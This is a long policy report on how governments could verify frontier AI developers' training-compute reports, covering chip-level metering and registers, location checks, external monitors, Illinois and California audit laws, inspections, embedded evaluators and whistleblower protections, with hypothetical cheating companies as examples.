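This resembles a proposal in *Governing Through the Cloud*. If only one country imposes checks, developers can move their work to a country without them. Heim and colleagues therefore suggested that a club of countries sell advanced chips only to places with proper oversight of compute, just as access to American banks depends on following rules against money laundering. They warned that this could harm the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies led in making chips. The November rule puts the same pressure on individual data centres, though its aim is to keep chips from China rather than to find out who is training which models.

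A scheme in which providers check their customers depends heavily on the providers' honesty. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, rents out computing power from data centres in South-East Asia to Chinese companies, and is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A firm under such suspicion can't vouch for its customers, so the authorities also need evidence about the data centre. Malaysia, where some of those data centres are, is about to start collecting such evidence. Its trade minister said in November that operators would have to disclose the chips they import and the power they use.

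## Could the chips themselves vouch for the figure?

A dishonest data centre operator can falsify its records, so several researchers have proposed designs in which each AI chip counts the computation it performs and signs the result with a secret key that the chip's owner can't read. An authority could then compare a compute report with thousands of signed records that neither the developer nor the data centre operator had written.

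No compute reporting law uses records from the chips themselves yet, and chipmakers have built only some of the hardware needed to produce them. Tools for tracking where chips are will probably come first, because Congress is close to requiring them for exports.

### How a chip would report its own work

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts such a system would need, which would work together in four steps.

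1. A meter on the chip counts operations. The performance counters that chips already have are meant for finding faults and tuning performance, and the chip's user can reset them. A secure meter would have to prevent this, and also keep its total when the power goes off, or an owner could wipe the record by pulling the plug.
2. The chip signs the count. It holds a pair of linked keys, a private one that never leaves the chip and a public one that anybody can have. A valid signature shows that the record came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the count was right, because the chip would sign a corrupted count in the same way.
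3. The verifier looks up the public key in a register of chips and their owners. A match shows that the chip is genuine and identifies its owner, but the verifier can't tell from the register whether other chips are missing from it.
4. The verifier adds up the records. The sum is the number of operations that the owner's registered chips performed in a given period. This isn't yet a figure for training compute, because the chips may have trained several models or answered customers' questions.

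The register matters because a company could hand over records for only some of its chips. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical company that used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and reported 1.2 × 10^26, trained its model on 50,000 H100s of its own. Each chip's meter would show about 6 × 10^21 operations. Alder could hand over genuine records from 20,000 chips, and they would add up to the figure in its report. The authority would need the register to see that Alder had another 30,000 chips it hadn't accounted for.

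The meter's usefulness also depends on what it counts. O'Gara and colleagues cite a proposal to count clock cycles, which are easy to track and fairly hard to falsify. But a chip's clock keeps running while the chip waits for data, so the authority would learn little more from this count than from the chip-hours on an invoice. A count of arithmetic operations is more useful, although it would include the repeated calculations that the European method leaves out.

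Ansari compares three ways to build the meter. Adapting the counters that chips already have is the cheapest, but it is the weakest against a determined cheat, who could reach them through the chip's firmware, its built-in control software. Another design scatters about 10,000 security blocks across the chip. Each block would have up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use no more than 0.5% of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many of the blocks, though each one is physically exposed.

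The remaining design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure between the chip and everything it communicates with. One processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but all the chip's data has to pass through it, and nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down. Ansari suggests using adapted counters for domestic regulation where data centres cooperate, and enclosures where the authority needs more assurance.

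### Linking the operations to a model

If the authority insisted on records from all 50,000 chips, Alder could still claim that 30,000 of them had been serving customers. To test this claim, the authority would need to know what the chips were working on.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check the figure. The chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights that an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep a "training transcript" with enough information about each run to show how it had produced those weights. The authority would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

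An inspector would take snapshots of the weights on a random sample of Alder's chips and ask for the training transcript behind each one. The inspector could then rerun a short stretch of the training to check whether the transcript led to those weights. Serving customers doesn't change a model's weights, so snapshots that showed them changing from week to week would contradict Alder's story.

The sample can be small. If a company has a million registered chips and uses 10,000 of them for a secret run, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the secret run uses only 1,000 chips, the inspector needs a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

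Transcripts would also help with discarded experiments. Alder could no longer just say that most of its computing went on failed runs, because it would have to produce transcripts for them. An authority could also apply its own counting rules to the transcripts, instead of accepting the developer's view of what belongs in the total.

But a transcript contains much of what a developer most wants to keep secret. A **trusted execution environment** could help. This is a protected area of a chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner alter the program or read its data. The authority and the developer could agree on a checking program and run it there on the snapshots and the transcript, so that the authority would learn only whether the two matched.

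Cloud companies already sell this kind of protection to customers who don't want the provider to see their data, and the H100 supports it on a single chip. Extending it to a frontier training run is much harder. O'Gara and colleagues expected that groups of chips would need extra hardware to encrypt the traffic between them. They also noted that a trustworthy result from one chip is little evidence about a job spread across thousands.

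Rerunning part of the training requires a computer that both sides trust not to leak the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call that "a tall order" for rival countries. A domestic regulator might be able to use a secure government laboratory, if developers agreed to send their models there or the law required them to.

Shavit's scheme has two other weaknesses. Older chips may not be able to run the necessary firmware, and an owner with physical access could tamper with the chip.

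### Chips outside the register

None of this finds Birch, the hypothetical company that files no report, if Birch's chips aren't in the register. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used data from Epoch AI to show how large this gap could be. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It had traced only 15% of the world total to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large, visible sites.

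Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, Epoch attributed about 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 60 days would take 57,000 H100s, less than 2% of that 3.4 million. Most of these chips are probably used for ordinary purposes, but nobody could rule out a reportable run from the ownership data alone.

Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 34% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach the European threshold in about five weeks and the American one in just over eleven months. A company willing to wait that long could therefore train a reportable model at a site that satellites might miss.

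Koopmanschap and Barten looked at eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals focused more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. They expect that, as dangerous models come to need less compute, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of any such scheme to fail.

New chips are much easier to register. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-speed memory that goes with them. With these companies' cooperation, an authority could record every AI chip as it left the factory. It would then have to search only for chips that were already in use when recording began.

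Chips could also be designed so that Birch has to identify itself. O'Gara and colleagues describe a system called **offline licensing**, in which a chip needs a new digital licence after performing a set amount of work and slows down or stops without one. Birch would have to apply for licences to finish its training run. Intel already sells chips with some functions that customers pay to unlock, so the basic idea is already in use. But whoever issued the licences could halt a company's computing by withholding them, which is far more power than an authority needs to check a report.

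### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A register goes out of date when owners move or sell their chips. To keep it accurate, servers in known places could send each chip a message over the internet and time the signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the reply comes back in four thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Using several servers narrows down the area.

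Internet traffic takes indirect routes, so the verifier has to estimate how much delay is normal. An owner could make a chip seem closer to a server than it is by renting a faster private line. Slowing the replies down is less useful to a smuggler, because the authority can treat a chip it can't locate as missing. An owner who stole the chip's private key could defeat the check completely by loading the key onto another chip in an approved location.

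Even a working location check shows only where a chip is, not what it has been computing. American lawmakers care about location mainly because of smuggling to China. They introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill would also require chipmakers to share credible information about chips that may have gone to banned buyers.

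The Act may not lead to any new hardware. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. This could be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure such as a periodic audit. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as the possible methods. Location signals are the strictest of these, and Commerce would decide which to use.

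The bill isn't law yet, but its chances improved sharply on 3 December 2026, when Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. He was the last congressional leader whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If it does so this month and keeps the committee's timetable, Commerce will have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

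The chip industry has given mixed answers on whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could of course do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked about his account.

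Nvidia has since partly settled the matter. On 30 November it announced that customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track the location of processors for American government audits. It is unconfirmed how well it would work if a customer tried to cheat.

The Act and Nvidia's new rule apply only abroad, which is their main limit for compute reporting. Neither would help an authority find Birch if Birch trained its model in the United States. But they would give chipmakers and officials practice in running a large register, and a later law could extend it to chips in the United States and add operation counts to the location data.

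### Measuring from outside the chip

Devices attached to existing hardware could supply evidence sooner than redesigned chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes power meters and network monitors that detect tampering and send signed readings to a verifier. These would record how much energy the chips used and how they communicated, but not what happened inside the computation, so they would leave much the same uncertainty about the total as the electricity readings described earlier.

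Network traffic is more informative than power if a device can record all of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would tap the connections in a cluster and process the traffic for later checking. Neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. The recordings would be evidence of computing use, but somebody would still have to compare them with the jobs the developer had declared. So far the device is only an outline of a design.

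Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the network instead of recording it. For example, a data centre could divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to customers but not the large updates that chips exchange during training. If Alder had set up 30,000 chips this way, it could show that they hadn't contributed efficiently to a large training run, without revealing anything about the work they did.

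Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the chips. But a few compromised devices could weaken it by carrying training updates between the groups. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that developers are learning to train models with less communication between chips, which would make slow connections less of an obstacle.

### How soon could this work?

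In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But they said the vast majority of the verification methods they had studied would need years of research first.

Ansari's April 2026 review suggests that the pessimistic half of that assessment has held up better. It rates on-chip metering as still needing research and cites a study that found no working prototypes. It also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. On that schedule, a project begun in January 2027 would be finished between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

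External sensors have at least been tested in the laboratory. But Gargiulo and Kulp used their clip-on power probe only to sort jobs into types, which falls far short of measuring the compute of a full training run.

The UN board consulted experts about hardware that rival governments could rely on. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic thought it would never be possible. If the optimists are even roughly right about the cost, developing the hardware would cost less than Clark estimates for a single training run at the American threshold. At that cost, it seems worth trying, even with a substantial chance of failure.

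*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that countries can't currently verify each other's compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. It proposes installing simple, single-purpose verification devices in data centres and building a separate data centre, checked by all sides, for confidential calculations.

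Harack and colleagues deliberately chose difficult assumptions, including that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would quickly reduce the compute a capable model needs. If their plan works under those conditions, a version for one country's own companies should be easier. But "serious effort" would take money and political support that no government has yet committed to compute reporting.

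### Could the owner cheat?

Chip security normally protects an owner from outsiders, but here the owner is the one who might tamper with the chip, and it has the chip in its own building for years. O'Gara and colleagues note that the electron microscopes and ion beams used to inspect and alter chips are getting cheaper, and that researchers have found security holes in existing trusted execution environments.

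Designers can make tampering harder by surrounding the chip with a fine mesh of sensors and having it erase its keys if anyone breaks through. O'Gara and colleagues also mention coating the chip with a thin layer of nanothermite, an explosive-like material that would destroy it. Such measures need to be extremely reliable. If each chip gave a false alarm only once in ten years, a cluster of 50,000 chips would still have about 14 false alarms a day. That would be a nuisance if the chips only sent warnings, but disastrous if each false alarm destroyed a chip.

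A company also has to cheat on a large scale to make it worthwhile. To bring its total down from 3 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^26, Alder would have to falsify the records of at least 30,000 chips. If it had to open each chip by hand, its staff would notice and an inspector would probably find the damage. Seals that reveal tampering without preventing it might therefore be enough against a company.

Software flaws are a more serious worry, because an attack that works on one chip will probably work on all 50,000 and may leave no visible trace. Chipmakers could fix known flaws in updates and in each new generation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design as well, so that one attack doesn't work on every chip.

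### Surveillance and commercial harm

Governments have tried to put monitoring into hardware before. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which would have let officials listen to encrypted phone calls if they established their legal authority. It met strong opposition over privacy and security weaknesses, and was never widely used. Any plan for AI chips that report to the government will remind people of the Clipper chip.

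The comparison is fair, but a compute meter could be much less intrusive. It would apply only to the most powerful AI chips, which made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and it would report only total compute, not the content of anyone's work. O'Gara and colleagues recommend publishing the design of the monitoring parts so that owners can see what they send, and sharing data only with the owner's knowledge. These safeguards are convincing for a simple meter, but less convincing for snapshots of a model's weights, which thieves would want to steal.

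Chipmakers and their customers would also face practical problems. AI chips produce a lot of heat, which a sealed enclosure could trap, and technicians can't easily repair a chip they aren't allowed to touch. Some developers want to disconnect their clusters from the internet for security, which would interfere with remote checks. And foreign buyers may prefer chips that don't send information to the US government.

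Companies could also benefit commercially. If the American government could see where chips were and how they were being used, it would have less reason to extend export controls to more countries, and Nvidia could keep selling there. The UN board adds that much of the same technology would help developers protect their models from theft, which they already want to do. Neither benefit is certain, but they give companies some reason to cooperate.

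Perhaps the strongest practical objection is that factories are making more and more chips without any of these features, and every year of delay adds to the stock. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years, so the old stock would eventually wear out. Frontier developers also tend to buy the newest chips, so meters would cover the largest runs first. But a few thousand older chips will be able to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP for as long as they keep working.

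### Why rival states need stronger proof

A domestic regulator doesn't need perfect hardware, because the signed records would only have to show that something was wrong. If the regulator found 30,000 chips without records, it could order Alder to explain, question the engineers and take the company to court. This assumes that it has adequate legal powers, which several of the authorities described earlier lack.

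If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, neither could subpoena the other, so each would have to rely on what it could observe or what the other allowed it to see. A state that wanted to cheat might also have its own chip laboratories and intelligence services, and far more to gain than a company trying to avoid a fine. Seals that reveal tampering would deter it less, because it might decide that the advantage was worth being caught.

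The two sides would also have to trust the measuring equipment. Chinese officials would be unlikely to trust readings from a security module designed in California, because it might contain a backdoor for American spies, and American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese one. The UN board therefore says that several countries would have to audit the hardware and software together. It also suggests neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard jointly.

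Secrecy makes this harder still, because armed forces and intelligence agencies will use some of the same chips, and a government that proves what those chips are doing may reveal military secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. They point out that better verification has made agreements possible before, including the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles.

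Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving each other more access, for example by letting foreign inspectors into data centres to count the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes further by requiring owners to switch off chips if inspectors can't establish that they aren't being used for banned training. Inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stayed off. At Clark's rate of $2 per chip-hour, switching off 50,000 H100s would cost $2.4 million a day. Governments that feared each other's AI programmes might accept that cost, but a regulator with the power to demand Alder's logs could resolve the same doubt for far less.

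## Could auditors, inspectors or insiders do the checking?

People can check a compute figure without waiting for new chips. An auditor could review the developer's records, a government inspector could visit the data centre, and an employee could tell the authorities what the company did. Each would see different evidence, and they differ most in what they could do about Birch, the hypothetical company that never files a report.

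| Checker | Evidence | Who appoints and pays | Would they catch a false report, like Alder's? | Would they catch a missing report, like Birch's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Records and staff that the company makes available | Usually the company | Yes, if the audit covers compute and the records are genuine | No, because Birch would have to hire the auditor |
| Inspector | The building, its chips and its logs | The government | Yes, with access to the logs | Only if the site is on the inspector's list |
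| Embedded evaluator (an outsider who works inside the company) | The company's daily work | The company invites them; who pays is unconfirmed | Probably | No, unless Birch invites one |
| Insider | Whatever their job shows them | Nobody appoints them, but some schemes pay rewards | Yes, if they know what the company reported | Yes, if they know that the company filed nothing |

### What the Illinois audits will cover

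Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same compute threshold as California's and New York's laws, 10^26 operations. The audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

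These developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer published with redactions. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies or notes.

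The auditor's report must cover the company's internal controls and any significant departures from the rules. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still black out trade secrets.

The audit covers one section of the Act, which DLA Piper (2026) describes as the section on frontier AI frameworks. That section also contains the rules on transparency reports and false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't mention checking training compute. From 2027, developers must file a separate disclosure statement with the state. The audit doesn't cover this statement, which doesn't have to include compute.

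An auditor may end up counting compute anyway, because transparency reports are compulsory only for frontier models. To check that a company published every report it owed, the auditor has to know which of its models used more than 10^26 operations. If the company says one of them used 0.95 × 10^26, a careful auditor would ask for the training logs, which the Act's access rule seems broad enough to cover. A less careful auditor could accept the company's own list of frontier models.

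Either way, auditing helps only with companies that already admit to having a frontier model. A company that wrongly puts its only large model below the threshold would never hire an auditor, and Birch, which has no revenue, wouldn't need one even if it counted its compute honestly.

### California's rules for auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly says that developers don't have to hire one, but they may want to, because a court can take an audit into account if someone sues over harm caused by a developer's AI.

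The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A company's method of counting training compute could well fit that definition, since the count determines whether SB 53 applies to it. But SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so this one would be voluntary.

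AB 1405 would be useful if a developer hired an auditor to check its compute count, because the auditor has to describe the limits of its work, including anything within the audit's scope that it didn't assess and any serious gaps in its access. An auditor who never saw the compute logs would have to disclose that. The auditor must also keep its evidence for ten years, and members of the public can report misconduct to the state.

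Lawmakers also weakened a rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier version barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars an individual from seeking or accepting one only while taking part in the audit.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". That may be true for the companies that signed the White House accord, which are due to have outside auditors by the end of 2026, but for state law 2027 looks more like a year of preparation.

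### How deep would an audit have to go?

AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, has proposed much more thorough checks in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from one where the auditor mostly has to believe what the company says to one where the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to deceive them.

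| Level | Length and rough cost | Evidence about compute | Would it find an undisclosed training run? | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements about its training | No | Available |
| 2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Records of how the company allocated its compute, and samples of training logs | No | Early to mid-2026 |
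| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Detailed logs and cryptographically supported compute accounting | Yes, if it is large and the accounting is good enough | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, signed records from hardware, and surprise inspections | Yes, even a fairly small one | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues would start with level 1 for frontier AI in general and aim for level 2 soon at the most advanced companies. At level 2, an auditor could probably catch a careless miscount by comparing the company's figure with its allocation records. Alder, which understated its compute on purpose, would have a fair chance of avoiding detection if it had prepared its records well, because the auditor sees only samples and assumes that the company isn't lying.

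Audits become really useful for enforcing a compute threshold at Level 3. In the paper's sample finding for this level, the auditor confirms that there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed size. A regulator couldn't ask for much more from a company it already knew about. If the audit cost $3 million a year, that would be about 3% of Clark's figure of $104 million for a single run at the American threshold.

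The dates for the higher levels depended on large investments beginning soon after January 2026. Brundage and colleagues say level 4 is currently infeasible. Late 2027 looks optimistic for a level that relies on signed records from hardware. Chips that meter their own work wouldn't be widespread before mid-2032 on the schedule in Ansari's review.

The paper also makes a good case for auditing the whole company instead of one product. A developer may have a carefully tested public chatbot and a riskier model that only its own staff use, and an audit of the chatbot would miss the riskier model. Compute records could reveal it if they showed a lot of chip use that the company couldn't explain. Unexplained use may also mean that the company lost track of what its teams were doing, which an auditor would want to know too.

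### How Europe checks carbon emissions

Since 2005, power stations and factories in the European Union's emissions trading system have reported their own greenhouse gas emissions, and independent private verifiers have checked the reports. The system covers roughly 10,000 sites, along with airlines and, since 2024, ships.

A site needs a permit and a monitoring plan approved by the national authority before it can operate. Most operators calculate their emissions rather than measure the gas leaving the chimney. They multiply the fuel they burned by a figure for its carbon content, much as a developer can calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips by hours and speed.

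By 31 March each year, the operator must submit a verified report for the previous year. The operator chooses and pays the verifier, but a national accreditation body decides who is qualified and can withdraw that status. The verifier normally visits the site, traces the reported total back to meters and fuel invoices, and decides whether the report contains a material error. An error counts as material at 2% for sites that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year and at 5% for smaller ones.

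The operator then has until 30 September to hand over one emission allowance for each tonne. If it hands over too few, it pays €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the allowances. The authority also publishes the operator's name. An operator that submits no verified report can't transfer its allowances to anyone else, and the authority estimates the emissions itself, erring on the high side.

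In the 2015 *Nordzucker* case, the EU's Court of Justice decided that the €100 penalty doesn't apply automatically when an operator has handed over enough allowances to match its verified report but the report later proves too low. Each member state sets its own penalties for such underreporting.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the system's reputation might suggest. The Commission's carbon market reports show that operators responsible for about 99% of emissions hand over their allowances on time, but this shows only that they cover the emissions they report. The European Court of Auditors found in 2015 that national authorities hadn't always carried out the checks well or consistently. Most sites have no separate measurement to compare with the verified figure, so it's hard to know how much error remains.

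### Where the likeness to compute fails

A power station can't legally operate without a permit, so the authority has a list of everyone who should report and knows on 1 April whose report is missing. Authorities enforcing compute laws have no such list of data centres, and an authority that has never heard of Birch can't estimate Birch's compute on its behalf.

The emissions verifier also has better outside evidence. Fuel suppliers keep their own records, and a tonne of gas produces about the same amount of carbon dioxide wherever it burns. A developer that owns its data centre may have no invoice for chip time, and even a genuine invoice gives only an upper limit on training compute.

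Verifiers also need an agreed method. Emissions rules specify which fuels and processes to count and how. Compute laws differ on synthetic data, and the Illinois Act, which uses the same definition as California and New York, doesn't mention it. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different totals from the same logs.

Emissions and compute reporting also create different incentives. A factory that understates its emissions by 3% saves 3% of its allowances. Understating compute by 3% gains most developers nothing, but it could free a developer just above a threshold from every duty tied to that threshold. Compute reports near the threshold therefore need to be at least as accurate as emissions reports, yet the European Commission accepts compute estimates that are up to 30% out. At that tolerance, it is unclear whether a model is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold if its reported compute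 is between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP. A 2% tolerance would narrow that range to about 0.98 to 1.02 × 10^25.

Some of these differences come from the law. Without new technology, a government could register large data centres, define what to count and tighten the tolerance after training ends.

### Can the company's own auditor be trusted?

An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The Illinois Act and both California laws forbid or limit financial ties, but the auditor may still want to be hired again. If it insists on a higher compute figure, the developer could fall under a law it had hoped to avoid, and could then look for a more agreeable auditor.

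Someone other than the audited company can choose and pay the auditor. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would require the payment to come from an outside source. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that supervises the accountants of American public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. From 2027 Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, so legislators could add the auditors' fees to that charge and let the state assign the auditors.

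A shortage of qualified people makes it harder for auditors to be independent. Many of those who understand frontier training work, or used to work, for the companies that need auditing. AB 1405 bars an auditor from assigning people who worked on the subject of the audit at the same company in the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible but shrinks an already small pool of candidates.

This objection is less serious for audits of compute alone. Judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes rare expertise, while comparing job logs with chip-hours is closer to bookkeeping. An accountant working with an engineer who knows how training clusters operate could probably do most of it. There are also few companies to audit. In 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that at most 15 were above the American thresholds, and 15 audits at level 2 would cost about $15 million a year.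 *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes letting a lead auditor hire specialists for different parts of the work, which would help.

Companies have reason to fear for their secrets. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen research from at least two frontier AI companies, and several developers may end up sharing one auditor who knows all their methods. Companies in other industries have found ways to manage this risk. When one firm considers buying another, for example, a "clean team" may study the confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would give an unfair advantage. Similarly, an auditor could work on the AI developer's premises, using a monitored computer.

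Newer tools might let auditors examine a system without either side seeing the other's secrets. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested one with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on H100 chips, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Auditors shouldn't usually need these tools to check a compute count, because they don't have to see the training data or model weights. The logs they check could still reveal sensitive details, such as how many tokens the company used or how efficiently it trains.

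The Illinois rules may protect secrets too strictly. If an auditor can't copy anything or take notes, it will struggle to show the Attorney General how it reached its figure. One solution would be to seal a copy of the relevant logs at the developer's office, where officials could examine them later if they doubted the figure.

### What inspectors could find

A government inspector can enter a site uninvited if the law gives a right of entry. *Certified Safe* proposes random audits of data centres as part of its licensing scheme. A developer planning to cross the compute threshold would first need a "Training Authorization", and its application would have to describe the model, the training timeline and the capabilities it expected at different stages. The regulator would verify the agreed security measures before training began and monitor the run.

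Such a licence would make an inspector's job much easier. An inspector who found 50,000 chips training one model could ask to see the licence, which today's laws don't require. The inspector could also compare the size of the cluster and the length of the run with those given in the licence application.

Random visits don't have to cover every site to deter cheating. Suppose 100 data centres could host Birch's run, and inspectors visit five of them at random each month. The run uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which at 40% utilisation takes 104 million chip-hours, or about three months on 50,000 H100s. Inspectors would have about a 14% chance of visiting the right site during training. With 20 visits a month, the chance rises to about 49%.

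Good record-keeping would make the same five visits far more effective without adding inspectors. If operators had to keep job logs for nine months after a run, inspectors could discover Birch's training at any time during the year. The chance of at least one visit in that year is about 46%. This assumes that the logs are genuine and that Birch's data centre is one of the 100 on the list.

Whether a 14% chance is enough depends on the consequences. A $1 million fine would cost Birch $140,000 on average, which is trivial compared with the cost of the run, about $208 million for 104 million chip-hours at $2 each. (Clark's figure of $104 million for a run a third of this size adds 50% for bugs and crashed runs, which the $208 million does not include.) Under a licensing scheme, the regulator could presumably also stop the run. A developer that could lose most of its $208 million would take a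 14% risk more seriously.

Inspections burden honest companies too. An unannounced visitor to a secure building is a security risk, and technicians may have to stop work to answer questions. Rows of chips look much the same whether they are training a model or running one for customers, so the inspector would also need technical help, and a short visit may reveal little without the logs.

### Outsiders inside the company

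In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. It is unconfirmed whether either has since brought any in, who would pay them, or what they would be allowed to see and publish.

An evaluator based in the company would have an advantage over an auditor who came once a year. A frontier training run occupies a large share of a developer's chips for weeks, and staff talk about it, plan around it and compete with it for resources. An evaluator with access to the company's internal schedules would be unlikely to miss such a run. Similarly, auditors at Level 3 of AVERI's scheme review decisions about major training runs as the company makes them.

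But an evaluator who knows about a run can't check a compute report without knowing what the company told the government. If the evaluator's contract forbids contact with regulators, the evaluator might be able to report a discrepancy only to the company's management. The two companies could fix this by agreeing in advance that evaluators may report unfiled or false notices directly to the authority. But the arrangement is voluntary, so the companies could end it, and the evaluators would be working at companies every regulator already knows well.

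### What employees know, and whether they can say it

Birch can keep out auditors and evaluators, but it needs staff to train a model. Engineers keep the cluster running and know how many chips it uses. Researchers know the number of parameters and training tokens, which is enough to estimate training compute with the standard formula. Someone in finance pays for the electricity or the rent.

Fewer people know whether the company told the government. An engineer may assume that the lawyers have filed the notice, and may never have seen the figure they relied on. Any employee will be able to look for the company's name on the public lists of registered developers in New York and Illinois. The lists won't help employees spot a false figure, because neither state has to publish the figures.

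Even if each person who knows about an unreported run is unlikely to speak up, the chance that someone will can be large. If 50 people know and each has a 2% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If fear of losing their jobs cuts each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 39%. The real figures are unknown, and people who work together probably don't decide independently, but the example shows why protecting whistleblowers could matter a lot.

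The Illinois General Assembly has given some employees fairly strong protection. A developer may not punish them for telling the state or a federal authority that it has broken the Act, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. Large developers must also let them report problems anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on the investigation. These protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, as in California's SB 53. Other staff have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

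Many of the people who might know about a run don't work for the developer. The Illinois protections wouldn't apply to a technician at a cloud company, for example, because they cover only the developer's own employees. An authority that wants tips about hidden runs should extend such protections to contractors and data-centre staff.

Secrecy agreements can silence people even when a court wouldn't enforce them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press reported them. An employee who isn't sure whether a contract is valid may stay silent rather than test it in court, particularly if much of their wealth is in the company's shares. A contract clause stating that staff may always report a suspected breach to the authorities would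 help this employee more than a right that appears only in a statute.

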